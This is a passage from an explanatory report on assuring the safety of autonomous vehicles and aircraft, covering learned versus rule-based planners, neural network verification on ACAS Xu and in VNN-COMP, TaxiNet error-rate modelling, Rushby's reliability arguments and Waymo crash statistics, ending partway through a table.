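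Planners that learn from human driving have nearly matched PDM-Closed or passed it in non-reactive tests, where the other cars only replay recordings. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) reports a non-reactive Val14 score of 93.0 for its learned planner, compared with 92.8 for PDM-Closed. In reactive traffic, the same planner scored 84.1 and PDM-Closed scored 92.1.

Much of this remaining lead may come from the simulated traffic. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the IDM cars with a learned traffic model that reproduces human driving more closely. On a set of hard scenes, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while Diffusion Planner's rose from 68.8 to 75.7. The new traffic model might in turn favour Diffusion Planner, since both use the same kind of generative model. But the score for replaying the human driver's path also rose, from 68.8 to 85.9, which suggests the new traffic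 is more realistic.

In 2026, Distelzweig and colleagues tested planners in eight kinds of traffic. A planner scored zero on a scene if it caused a collision, left the road or didn't reach its goal. In 1,000 scenes with many interactions, PPO, a planner trained by trial and error, outscored PDM-Closed in every kind of traffic, for example by 45 to 24 among IDM cars. In 1,000 random scenes, each planner scored higher in four of the eight kinds. PPO almost never caused a collision with copies of itself, but did so at least ten times as often with IDM cars, and more training did not close the gap.

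### Better beliefs or better decisions?

A learned planner may score well because it predicts other road users' movements better, or because it chooses better given the same predictions. Distelzweig and colleagues (2025) separated the two by giving planners the other road users' actual future movements in place of predictions. PDM-Closed's score rose only from 92.8 to 93.8 in non-reactive traffic. The score of DTPP, which learns both its predictions and its formula for comparing paths, fell from 64.5 to 53.7. DTPP may have adapted in training to the typical errors in its own predictions, so that accurate ones were unfamiliar input.

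Giving the planner better candidate paths helped far more than giving it better predictions. The researchers wrote a rule that also proposes paths into neighbouring lanes, and the resulting planner is listed as SPDM in the table. With 60 candidate paths, SPDM scored 63.7 on interPlan, while PDM-Closed scored 43.0 with 60 candidates that were all in its own lane. Both planners still predicted that all other road users would keep a constant speed and direction.

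All these planners received the true present positions of other road users. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) instead tested hand-written planners on the imperfect beliefs of a trained network. It replaced only the planner in UniAD, an end-to-end model that outputs objects, forecasts and road areas along with its plan. The tests ran in HUGSIM, a simulator that generates camera images from reconstructed real drives and adds cars that block or threaten the route.

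UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the 16 written planners did better, and the best scored 41.8. It searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles, then optimises speed and steering using the forecasts for moving ones. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best written planner completed the route using the same perception, so the network's beliefs were good enough and its planning was at fault. Both planners hit a car in another 131 runs. Look did not repeat those runs with true positions, so he cannot tell whether perception or planning caused the collisions.

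The written planner brought no improvement when other cars steered straight at it. UniAD did not forecast the turn, and a planner that relies on a wrong forecast can avoid the collision only by luck. The written planner may also improve stronger end-to-end models less. WA-JEPA, a learned model from 2026, scored 44.9 on the same scenes.

The navhard benchmark compares a planner that knows the true positions with others that must perceive them. Each planner plans four seconds ahead from a real scene, then plans again from artificial views that show what the cameras would record if the car had ended up somewhere slightly different (*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, 2025). In March 2026, PDM-Closed scored 56.6 with true positions, and DrivoR, the camera-based end-to-end model from *Driving on Registers*, scored 54.5. A car that kept its speed and direction scored 11.4. DrivoR kept a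 safe time to collision more often than PDM-Closed but made about 25% less progress, so the two drove differently despite their similar scores.

A further test with an older camera-based network shows that accurate beliefs and good plans can be only loosely connected. Replacing real images with artificial ones from the same positions lowered a standard measure of the accuracy of its map of the surroundings from 46.0 to 37.6, but its planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. Moving the car away from the human driver's path then reduced map accuracy only slightly further, to 36.9, but the planning score dropped to 44.2, because the network had learned to plan mainly from positions that human drivers get into.

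*PlanWAM* (2026) reports a learned planner that scores 0.6 points above the human driver on a related test. That test omits the artificial views, so navhard's creators discourage its use.

Knowing the true positions also gives a planner more information than perfect sensors could. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) points out that expert drivers in simulation react to road users hidden behind other objects and know everyone's exact speed. A car with perfect perception would still not see a child behind a parked van. PDM-Closed's scores therefore overstate how well its rules could perform on a street, even with flawless sensors.

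### Why written rules run out

PDM-Closed lacked lane changes, and engineers could fix this because they knew about the gap and could describe it. Open surroundings contain far more exceptions than anyone can list. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of unusual situation on the road, and the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common, the hundredth a hundredth as frequent, and so on. Rules for the 1,000 most common kinds would cover 62% of unusual situations, and rules for the 10,000 most common would cover 81%. Each tenfold increase in work would add about 19 percentage points.

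A network also needs examples of rare situations, but nobody has to describe them. This matters most when people cannot say what they are responding to. A driver can often tell from a pedestrian's posture or glance that she is about to step off the kerb, but few drivers could state the angle of the shoulders that gives it away or express it in pixels. Sifakis and Harel add that the same sensor reading can have several interpretations, and that some relevant facts cannot be observed. Adding rules does not help with these unobservable facts, and further training only improves the network's guess about them.

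Rules also become harder to maintain as their number grows, because they interact. A set of 1,000 rules has about 500,000 pairs that could conflict, and a set of 10,000 has about 50 million. Even the useful lane-change rule had a drawback, because SPDM's non-reactive score on ordinary Val14 scenes fell from 92.8 to 91.5 as the number of candidate paths rose from 15 to 60. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an analysis from a research institute concerned with AI risk, raises the question of whether a system with 100,000 logical rules would still be easier to understand than a statistical model with 100,000 parts.

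### Is the trade-off a myth?

MIRI describes a common view that AI's most capable methods tend to be its least transparent. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that this is a general rule. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a readable model is often just as accurate, and that people should look for one before they accept an opaque model with explanations added afterwards.

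Rudin's best-known example involves COMPAS, a commercial program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues found three rules that predict about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences.

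An algorithm learned these rules from data, yet anyone can read them. Rudin therefore defends readable models in general, whether engineers write them or an algorithm learns them.

She also gives a reason to expect such models to exist. Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and the larger this group, the more likely it is to include a simple one. Still, all the accurate models for a given task might be complicated.

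Rudin's evidence that simple models do as well comes mostly from structured data, meaning tables where each column already has a meaning, such as age or number of offences. A single pixel has no such meaning. Rudin accepts that images are harder, but thinks readable models could match opaque ones on images too. She cites *This Looks Like That* (2019), in which Chen, Li and colleagues built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images. It can show, for example, which training image of a wing it matched. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same design.

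Hoffmann and colleagues replied in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that the network's measure of similarity can differ from a person's judgment. Compressing an image, which people hardly notice, could change which parts the network scored as similar. People can read the comparison, but an opaque network still computes it. Sorting bird photographs into species is also much easier than finding every pedestrian in a moving street scene at night.

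A different reply is that accuracy should come first even where a trade-off exists. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors rightly prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because trials had shown that it worked. For cars, this argument needs evidence as good as a clinical trial. Simulator scores do not meet that standard, and crash rates from real roads are a separate kind of evidence. Training a network so that engineers can prove properties of it can also reduce accuracy, and Rudin's examples do not settle that trade-off.

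In a car, the benefit of learning over rules probably changes partway through the software. Rudin's case is weakest for camera images, and the pedestrian detectors show how much accuracy depended on the choice of method. Lidar is in between. Each point has coordinates in metres, so a short rule can establish that something solid is ahead, but no single point indicates whether it is a person or a litter bin. After detection, the car has a table of positions, speeds and classes, which is close to the data Rudin had in mind. On such data, the constant-velocity rule and PDM-Closed were competitive with learned methods in ordinary conditions.

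Rule-based planners did much worse where road users have to negotiate, and it is unclear how much of that loss is unavoidable. Part of PDM-Closed's low score in interactive scenes comes from its inability to change lanes, which SPDM corrects with a few more written rules. Neither planner has a rule for how other drivers respond to the car's actions, for example by letting it in.

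## What can be proved about trained networks

A learned component may be more accurate than written rules, but an engineer may still want proof that it never makes certain mistakes. Even a small network has too many possible inputs to check one by one, so a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of a network, handles a whole region of inputs at once. It calculates limits on what each layer can output for any input in the region. If the limits on the last layer rule out a violation, the property holds for every input in the region.

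### Bounding a network's output

Suppose a tiny network decides how much a car should slow down when it drifts away from the centre of its lane. The input x is the distance from the centre in metres, negative to the left and positive to the right. The network has two hidden neurons, and its output y is the reduction in speed in metres per second:

h₁ = max(0, x),  h₂ = max(0, −x),  y = 2h₁ + 2h₂

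An engineer wants to prove that the car never slows by more than 3 metres per second while it is within 1 metre of the centre. For x between −1 and 1, each hidden neuron outputs a number between 0 and 1, so the verifier bounds y between 0 and 4. This bound is too loose to prove the property because it allows both neurons to output 1 together, which would require the car to be a metre to the left and a metre to the right of the centre at the same time.

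The verifier therefore splits the region at x = 0. In the left half, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 2. The right half gives the same bound. The two halves cover the whole region, so the property holds. If either bound had been too loose, the verifier would have split that half again. Calculating bounds layer by layer is called bound propagation, and repeatedly bounding and splitting is called branch-and-bound.

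Better bounds make some splits unnecessary. If a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, a straight line limits its output from above:

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

In the example, this gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. The limit on y is then (x + 1) + (1 − x) = 2. The x terms cancel, so the verifier proves the property without splitting anything.

If the limit had been 1.5, the input x = 1 would have been a counterexample, because it gives y = 2. Many verifiers search for counterexamples first, since a single one disproves the property. If a verifier finds neither a proof nor a counterexample before time runs out, the engineer still does not know whether the property holds.

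A verifier can also split on whether a neuron's input is positive or negative. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of signs. In practice, the bounds often show that many neurons' inputs keep the same sign throughout the region, and one good bound can rule out a huge number of combinations at once.

### From a table to 45 networks

Researchers have tried these methods most often on ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft of ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS II. Its advice comes from an explicit probabilistic model. Engineers specified how likely each next state s′ is if the aircraft follows advisory a in state s, and assigned a cost c to near collisions and needless manoeuvres. A computer then calculated the expected total cost of every advisory in every state:

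Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states, and the minimum runs over the advisories available in each. The system issues the advisory with the lowest Q. Suppose a collision has a penalty of 10,000 and a turn has a penalty of 1. If flying straight leads to a collision with probability 0.001 and turning does so with probability 0.0002, the expected penalty is 10 for flying straight and 3 for turning, so the system advises a turn. The computer does these calculations before any flight and stores the results in a table. People wrote the model and set the penalties, but they did not choose the individual table entries.

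The table was very large, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, so all 45 fit into about 2.4 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. Each receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five advisories, which are no turn and a weak or strong turn to either side. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) reports that the networks performed about as well as the table in simulation.

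The networks do not match the table exactly. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites an earlier study of a similar compression, in which the networks agreed with the table about 95% of the time.

These networks receive a belief that other software has already formed, so they don't have to recognise anything. Every number in that belief has a defined meaning, so engineers could write exact requirements for single decisions. For example, the network must advise a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. The standard set has four requirements that apply to all 45 networks and six that each apply to one, which makes 186 checks. Some of the original checks took days or never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the three best verifiers settled all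 186 with a limit of about two minutes per check, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47.

Most of the failures concern one requirement, which is that a network should never rate "no turn" as the worst of the five options when the intruder is far away and much slower. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks violate it, and calculates that for one of them the violations make up at least 2.35% of the region the requirement covers. Such a violation might cause only a needless turn. But a network that met all ten requirements could still cause a collision, because none of them covers what happens after the aircraft turns and the network has to decide again.

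### Collisions in the closed loop

Bak and Tran checked the closed loop, meaning the networks together with the aircraft whose movements they change. To make the task as easy as possible for the system, they assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors have no errors, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally at the same altitude.

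Their method starts from the collisions and works backwards:

1. They divided all possible collision states into 1,267,200 boxes by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the difference in altitude was changing.
2. For each box, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded these earlier states to a grid, with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, and ran the networks on every grid point. They kept only the states in which a network would have given the advice that led to the collision.
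4. They repeated the last two steps, second by second. If no earlier states remained, the collision could not happen. If the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active, they had found a complete path to a collision.
5. They replayed each such path on the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft then missed each other, they made the grid finer and searched again.

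Rounding makes the search possible because the computer only has to run the networks on a finite list of inputs. It does not have to analyse their layers, so the method works for a network of any design, provided it has few input variables.

The search usually found a collision within a minute, and the collision also occurred with the original networks. In one case, the system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was slow and could not get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back. A third encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both angles mean that the intruder is directly behind, but they are at opposite ends of the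 network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so the researchers next considered only aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h). With a finer grid, they proved in 32 minutes that no collision is possible in this range. They found another collision just below it, at 964 feet per second.

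This proof covers a system that rounds its inputs before running the networks, which the original system doesn't do. An engineer could remove this difference by adding the rounding step to the aircraft's system, though this usually reduces performance slightly. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so they could enter and leave it between checks. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

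Their results apply to the networks of an early prototype. They did not run the same search on the original table, so it is unclear how many of the collisions the compression caused. A system that switches on too late for a slow aircraft might fail in the same way even with a perfect copy of the table.

Simulation would probably have missed the more unusual cases. When Bak and Tran simulated random encounters, about one in 88,000 ended in a collision when the aircraft were at equal altitude, and about one in 21 million when the altitude difference was changing. In 150 million encounters with a changing altitude difference, no collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, although the backward search had found one at 964. Engineers often judge such systems by how many collisions they prevent overall, so a system can score well even if it steers a few aircraft into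 collisions they would otherwise have avoided.

### Proofs without a time limit

Other closed-loop proofs have succeeded under narrower conditions. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer proved that networks inspired by ACAS X were safe under limits on how the aircraft can move. When they relaxed those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters. Bak and Tran describe a proof for a simplified horizontal system, which took 227 hours of processor time even though both aircraft's speeds were fixed. With the same two speeds, their own method proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute.

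In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) show how to prove safety for an unlimited time. They start from a control envelope, a written rule that lists every safe action in each state, and prove that any controller that stays inside it is always safe. The verifier then only has to prove that each of the network's decisions is inside the envelope.

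A simplified version of their cruise-control example shows why this is enough. A car approaches a slower one, which keeps a constant speed. If the gap is p, the closing speed is v and the strongest braking is B, the car can avoid a collision as long as

v² / (2B) < p

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs a gap of more than 10 metres to avoid a collision. If the network decides every tenth of a second, holding the current speed until the next decision uses up another metre. The envelope therefore requires braking unless the gap is more than 11 metres. Each time the network obeys this rule, the car still has enough room at the next decision. Like the requirements for ACAS Xu, this one concerns a single decision, but the researchers derived it from a proof about the whole journey. The proof still depends on the design-time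 world, in which the car in front never brakes.

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks that give vertical collision-avoidance advice. They proved that the networks are safe for an unlimited time in some scenarios. In others, they found every region of states where the network's decisions break the safety rule. Engineers can use these regions to retrain the network or to decide where a backup should take over.

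The 2026 competition included similar problems. One set had 12 networks with up to about 4,000 parameters, each combining a controller, a model of the machine and a safety certificate. A certificate is a function that marks out a set of safe states, and the verifier has to prove that the machine never leaves them. The best tools proved six certificates and refuted six. Another set, whose designers had trained an additional network to approximate a small drone's motion, concerned the drone's stability. The best tools proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted the rest. The proofs apply to a real drone only to the extent that the additional network approximates its motion correctly.

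### How large a network verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual contest for neural network verification tools. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won in 2026. It also won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). It combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. In the main part of the 2026 contest, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

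The table shows the winner's results on five sets of networks.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, image classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

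Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but more than a third of their problems remained unsolved after 100 seconds each. Transformers multiply and rescale their internal values in ways that are harder to bound than max(0, z). The problems also differ in how much of the image may change, which for VGG16 ranges from a single pixel to the whole image. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks.

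The released version of NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, the reasoning model for driving described earlier, has about 10 billion parameters. This is some 70 times as many as VGG16 and about 140,000 times as many as the small transformers, whose basic design it shares. It also takes video from several cameras as input, while VGG16 takes one still image. No result in the competition is close to a proof about such a model as a whole.

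The problem is also hard in theory. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for networks built from neurons like those in the lane example. This means that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, and that any other problem with quickly checkable answers can be converted into this one. The competition includes 100 such conversions. In each, the network outputs at least 1 for some permitted input if and only if a logical formula has a solution. The formulas are instances of 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, and the winner solved all 100.

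Because verification is NP-complete, a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem whose answers can be checked quickly. Nobody has found such an algorithm, but NP-completeness alone does not show that verification must take exponential time in the worst case.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and penalised the winner for one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. A false proof would probably go unnoticed in that set, because its designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and ACT received ten penalties elsewhere. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding can also cause errors. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic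 as exact, but the network rounds its numbers when it runs, so the two can differ on a result very close to the limit.

### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

Even if a verifier could check a car's whole perception network within seconds, engineers would still have to specify exactly what to prove. To prove that the network reports a pedestrian whenever an image contains one, they would have to define which arrays of brightness values contain a pedestrian. If they could write that definition, they could use it in the car instead of the network.

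Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, explain that engineers specify the behaviour of a learned component by means of data, such as its training examples. Learning, they observe, succeeds mainly on tasks for which a concise specification is difficult or impossible to write. Because examples leave the behaviour on other inputs uncertain, Rueß and Burton call for further requirements, such as resilience to small input changes. Researchers usually prove a property of this kind, local robustness, which is much weaker than correct recognition. They take one image x₀ with a known label and show that small changes leave the answer unchanged:

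if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then class(x) = class(x₀)

A typical ε is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Such a proof covers an enormous number of images, nearly all of which a person couldn't tell apart. It doesn't cover the same pedestrian a moment later, when she has turned her head and thousands of pixels have changed by much more. Robustness also doesn't imply correctness. If the network mistakes her for a litter bin, a verifier may be able to prove that it makes the same mistake for every nearby image. Researchers therefore count only images that the network also labels correctly.

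No useful classifier is robust around every possible image, so engineers cannot prove that one is. One could turn a picture of a pedestrian into a picture of a litter bin through a long series of tiny changes. If no tiny change ever altered the answer, the network would have to give both pictures the same label.

Some researchers describe changes that matter on a real machine. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a camera that moves slightly while pointed at objects in a room. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted six. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, which is less than a car's camera shakes whenever the engine is running.

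Another method uses a second network to define what an image can look like. In a set of 21 problems, a trained generator takes a distance and four numbers for other variations, and produces an image of a vehicle that far ahead. A perception network then estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network and tries to prove that the estimate is close to the original distance, which is a meaningful requirement for a car. The winner proved it for eight of the problems and refuted it for 12. But the generator is now part of the design-time world, and the proof covers only images that it can produce, which may not include, for example, a lorry with a bicycle on the back.

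Rueß and Burton suggest deriving the requirement for perception from the rest of the system. The engineer first calculates which beliefs lead the controller to act safely, then requires the perception network to produce one of them in every safe state. Suppose a car always brakes in time if it overestimates the distance to a pedestrian by less than 2 metres. That limit becomes the requirement, and the network may mistake the pedestrian for a cyclist. The limit is exact, but to prove that the network respects it, the verifier would have to know every image that a pedestrian at, say, 20 metres can produce, which again requires a definition in pixels.

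### What provable robustness costs in accuracy

Most networks are hard to verify because nothing in ordinary training keeps their bounds tight. Engineers can change the training so that it does. One method calculates two losses for each image and combines them:

L = (1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_bound

L_attack is the loss on the most harmful small change that a quick search can find. L_bound is the loss on the worst output that bound propagation can't rule out. α sets the balance between the two. Lowering L_bound pushes the network towards weights for which even simple bounds are tight.

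Ladner and colleagues include results for six of these networks, which their developer describes as state of the art. Four classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes such as cats and lorries. Networks trained only for accuracy label more than 95% of these photographs correctly. The table shows how much the new training reduces this accuracy, and how many images have a label that a verifier could prove correct and robust.

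| Change allowed per pixel | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Timed out after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

With changes of up to 8/255, which people barely notice, the better network mislabels more than 40% of photographs. No carmaker could use a pedestrian detector with that error rate, even if its correct answers were robust. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the two remaining networks classified about 41% and 42% of the images correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness for only 28% of the images.

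For changes of up to 2/255, the wide network is more accurate than the standard one, but the verifier completed fewer proofs for it. This may be partly because the verifier ran out of time more often. If every unfinished check had ended in a proof, the wide network's proved share would have been about 75%. Faster verifiers could therefore remove some of the apparent loss, but they can't recover the accuracy that a network lost in training, which is already about ten percentage points for changes of 2/255.

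### Replacing the camera with its error rates

If engineers can't prove that perception is right, they can measure how often it is wrong and prove something about the rest of the system. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A controller uses these estimates to steer.

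The researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the true position, and counted how often it confused one position with another. For the heading, they used three categories, numbered 0 to 2:

| True heading | Estimate 0 | Estimate 1 | Estimate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| 1 | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| 2 | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by the total for its row gives a probability. If the true heading is 0, TaxiNet is right 67.5% of the time (4,748 / 7,035). If it is 2, the network is right 51.6% of the time and outputs 0 in 37.7% of cases.

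The researchers replaced the camera and the network in their model of the system with these probabilities. The resulting model is small. In each step, an estimate is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on the aircraft's true position, then the controller chooses a steering action and the aircraft moves. A model checker can calculate the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway (more than 8 metres from the centre line) or turns more than 35 degrees off course. The size of the network no longer matters, and the analysis does not require a definition of a taxiway in pixels.

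The result is a probability of failure, and its accuracy depends on the counts. In 2,101 images with a true heading of 1, TaxiNet never reported heading 2, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also calculated ranges for the probability of failure that account for the limited data.

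The model treats errors in successive steps as independent, as does the calculation for the M-of-N tracking rule. Under this assumption, if the true heading is 2, the probability that TaxiNet outputs 0 five times in a row is 0.377⁵, or 0.8%. If the errors had a common cause, such as a shadow in all five images, the probability could be close to 38%.

The researchers tested a way to reduce the errors. Before using an estimate, the system applies a check extracted from the network itself. In the test, 82.1% of the images passed. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures it stops or switches to a safe mode. If failures were independent, three in a row would occur about 0.6% of the time. But a low sun in the camera could cause many failures in a row, and the aircraft would stop.

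Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images in operation resemble those they counted. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate counts for TaxiNet in bright and dark conditions, and they differ widely. When the aircraft was on the centre line and heading straight along it, the network estimated both correctly in 964 bright images and wrongly reported heading 1 in 44. In the dark, it was correct in 499 images and reported heading 1 in 621. A safety probability calculated from the bright images would therefore be far too optimistic in the dark, even if the calculation were correct. Engineers can build a separate model for each kind of lighting, but they first have to identify the conditions that matter and collect enough images of each.

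## Evidence from testing and operation where proof is missing

The TaxiNet researchers counted a network's errors image by image. For a whole car or aircraft, engineers count failures per mile or per hour, and they need more miles or hours to measure rarer failures.

### How long a machine must run without failing

Suppose a machine fails at a constant rate of λ per hour and its failures are independent. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, an engineer needs a T so long that a machine with rate λ would survive it only 5% of the time:

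e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For large aircraft, the usual target is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

Road deaths are more common. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half of 2026* gives the latest US rate as 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 294 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. A single death would raise the requirement to about 465 million miles.

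Good systems can easily fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths per 294 million miles, so it would have a 22% chance of driving that far without a death.

### Why Rushby thinks testing is not enough

In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, the computer scientist John Rushby estimates that an aircraft developer can test for about 100,000 hours, while all aircraft of one type together may fly for a billion hours. He estimates that a system that has run for 100,000 hours without failing has about a 50% chance of surviving another 100,000, and almost no chance of surviving a billion.

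One way to get these figures is to assume that, before testing, every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After r hours without a failure, the chance of surviving m more is then

(r + 1) / (r + m + 1)

This gives 50% for another 100,000 hours and 0.01% for a billion. Yet regulators do certify aircraft, and catastrophic software failures are very rare. According to Rushby, the confidence comes mainly from work done before the aircraft flies, when experts examine its requirements, design and code so closely that they have good reason to think the software has no dangerous faults.

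If p is the probability that the software has no such fault, and q is the probability that faulty software fails in any given hour, the chance of surviving n hours is

P(n) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

This chance never falls below p, however large n is. But 90% confidence isn't enough for a regulator who approves ten types of aircraft, because about one of the ten will have a fault. The regulator also needs some assurance that a faulty type will keep flying safely, which its record so far can provide.

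### Combining scrutiny with a record

A Bayesian calculation can combine the two kinds of evidence, but it requires a probability for each value of q, and nobody has a good way to determine these probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the problem by using whichever values of q make the prediction worst. Rushby credits the theory to Strigini, Povyakalo, Littlewood and Zhao at City University.

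If the system has survived r hours, the chance that it reaches n hours in total is

[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ʳ]

Suppose experts are 90% confident that there are no faults, and the fleet has flown 100 million of its expected billion hours without a failure. The worst value of q is then about 2.6 failures per billion hours. At this rate, a fault had a 77% chance of causing no failure so far, but has only a 7% chance of causing none over the full billion hours. Even in this worst case, the formula gives a 93% chance that the fleet completes its billion hours without a failure.

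Under the earlier assumption that all failure probabilities are equally likely, the same record gives only 10%. If the experts are 50% confident in the design, the conservative figure is 60%. Most of the final confidence therefore comes from the scrutiny, and the flying hours mainly limit the error if the experts were wrong.

No manufacturer can fly 100 million hours before selling an aircraft, but a new type doesn't need approval for its whole life at once. Rushby points out that only a few aircraft fly in the first six months, so test flights can support a prediction for that period. Flights in those six months then support a prediction for the next six, when more aircraft are in service. If each stage doubles the total hours, 90% confidence in the design guarantees at least a 97% chance of completing the next stage. If a fault appears, regulators can ground the fleet, as they did with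 the Boeing 787.

A value of p is much harder to find for a trained network. The scrutiny Rushby describes depends on requirements and a visible design, but he argues that machine learning supplies only training data. Engineers usually know that p is zero for a perception network because they have already seen the network make mistakes. With p = 0, the conservative method gives no guarantee, however long the record.

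Rushby also allows for software that is "quasi fault-free", meaning that any remaining faults are extremely unlikely to cause a failure. An engineer could try to argue that a car as a whole is quasi fault-free, even though its network mislabels some images, because later software corrects the errors or the car can drive safely despite them. But the engineer would need evidence about how often the errors coincide, which a list of the network's weights doesn't provide.

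### The largest robotaxi record

Waymo publishes the longest record of driverless operation available for this kind of analysis. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, while human drivers would be expected to have 58 over the same distance. They had about 183 crashes with any injury, compared with an expected 1,024, and 80 in which an airbag opened in any vehicle, compared with an expected 437.

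The table covers most of the crashes with injuries.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
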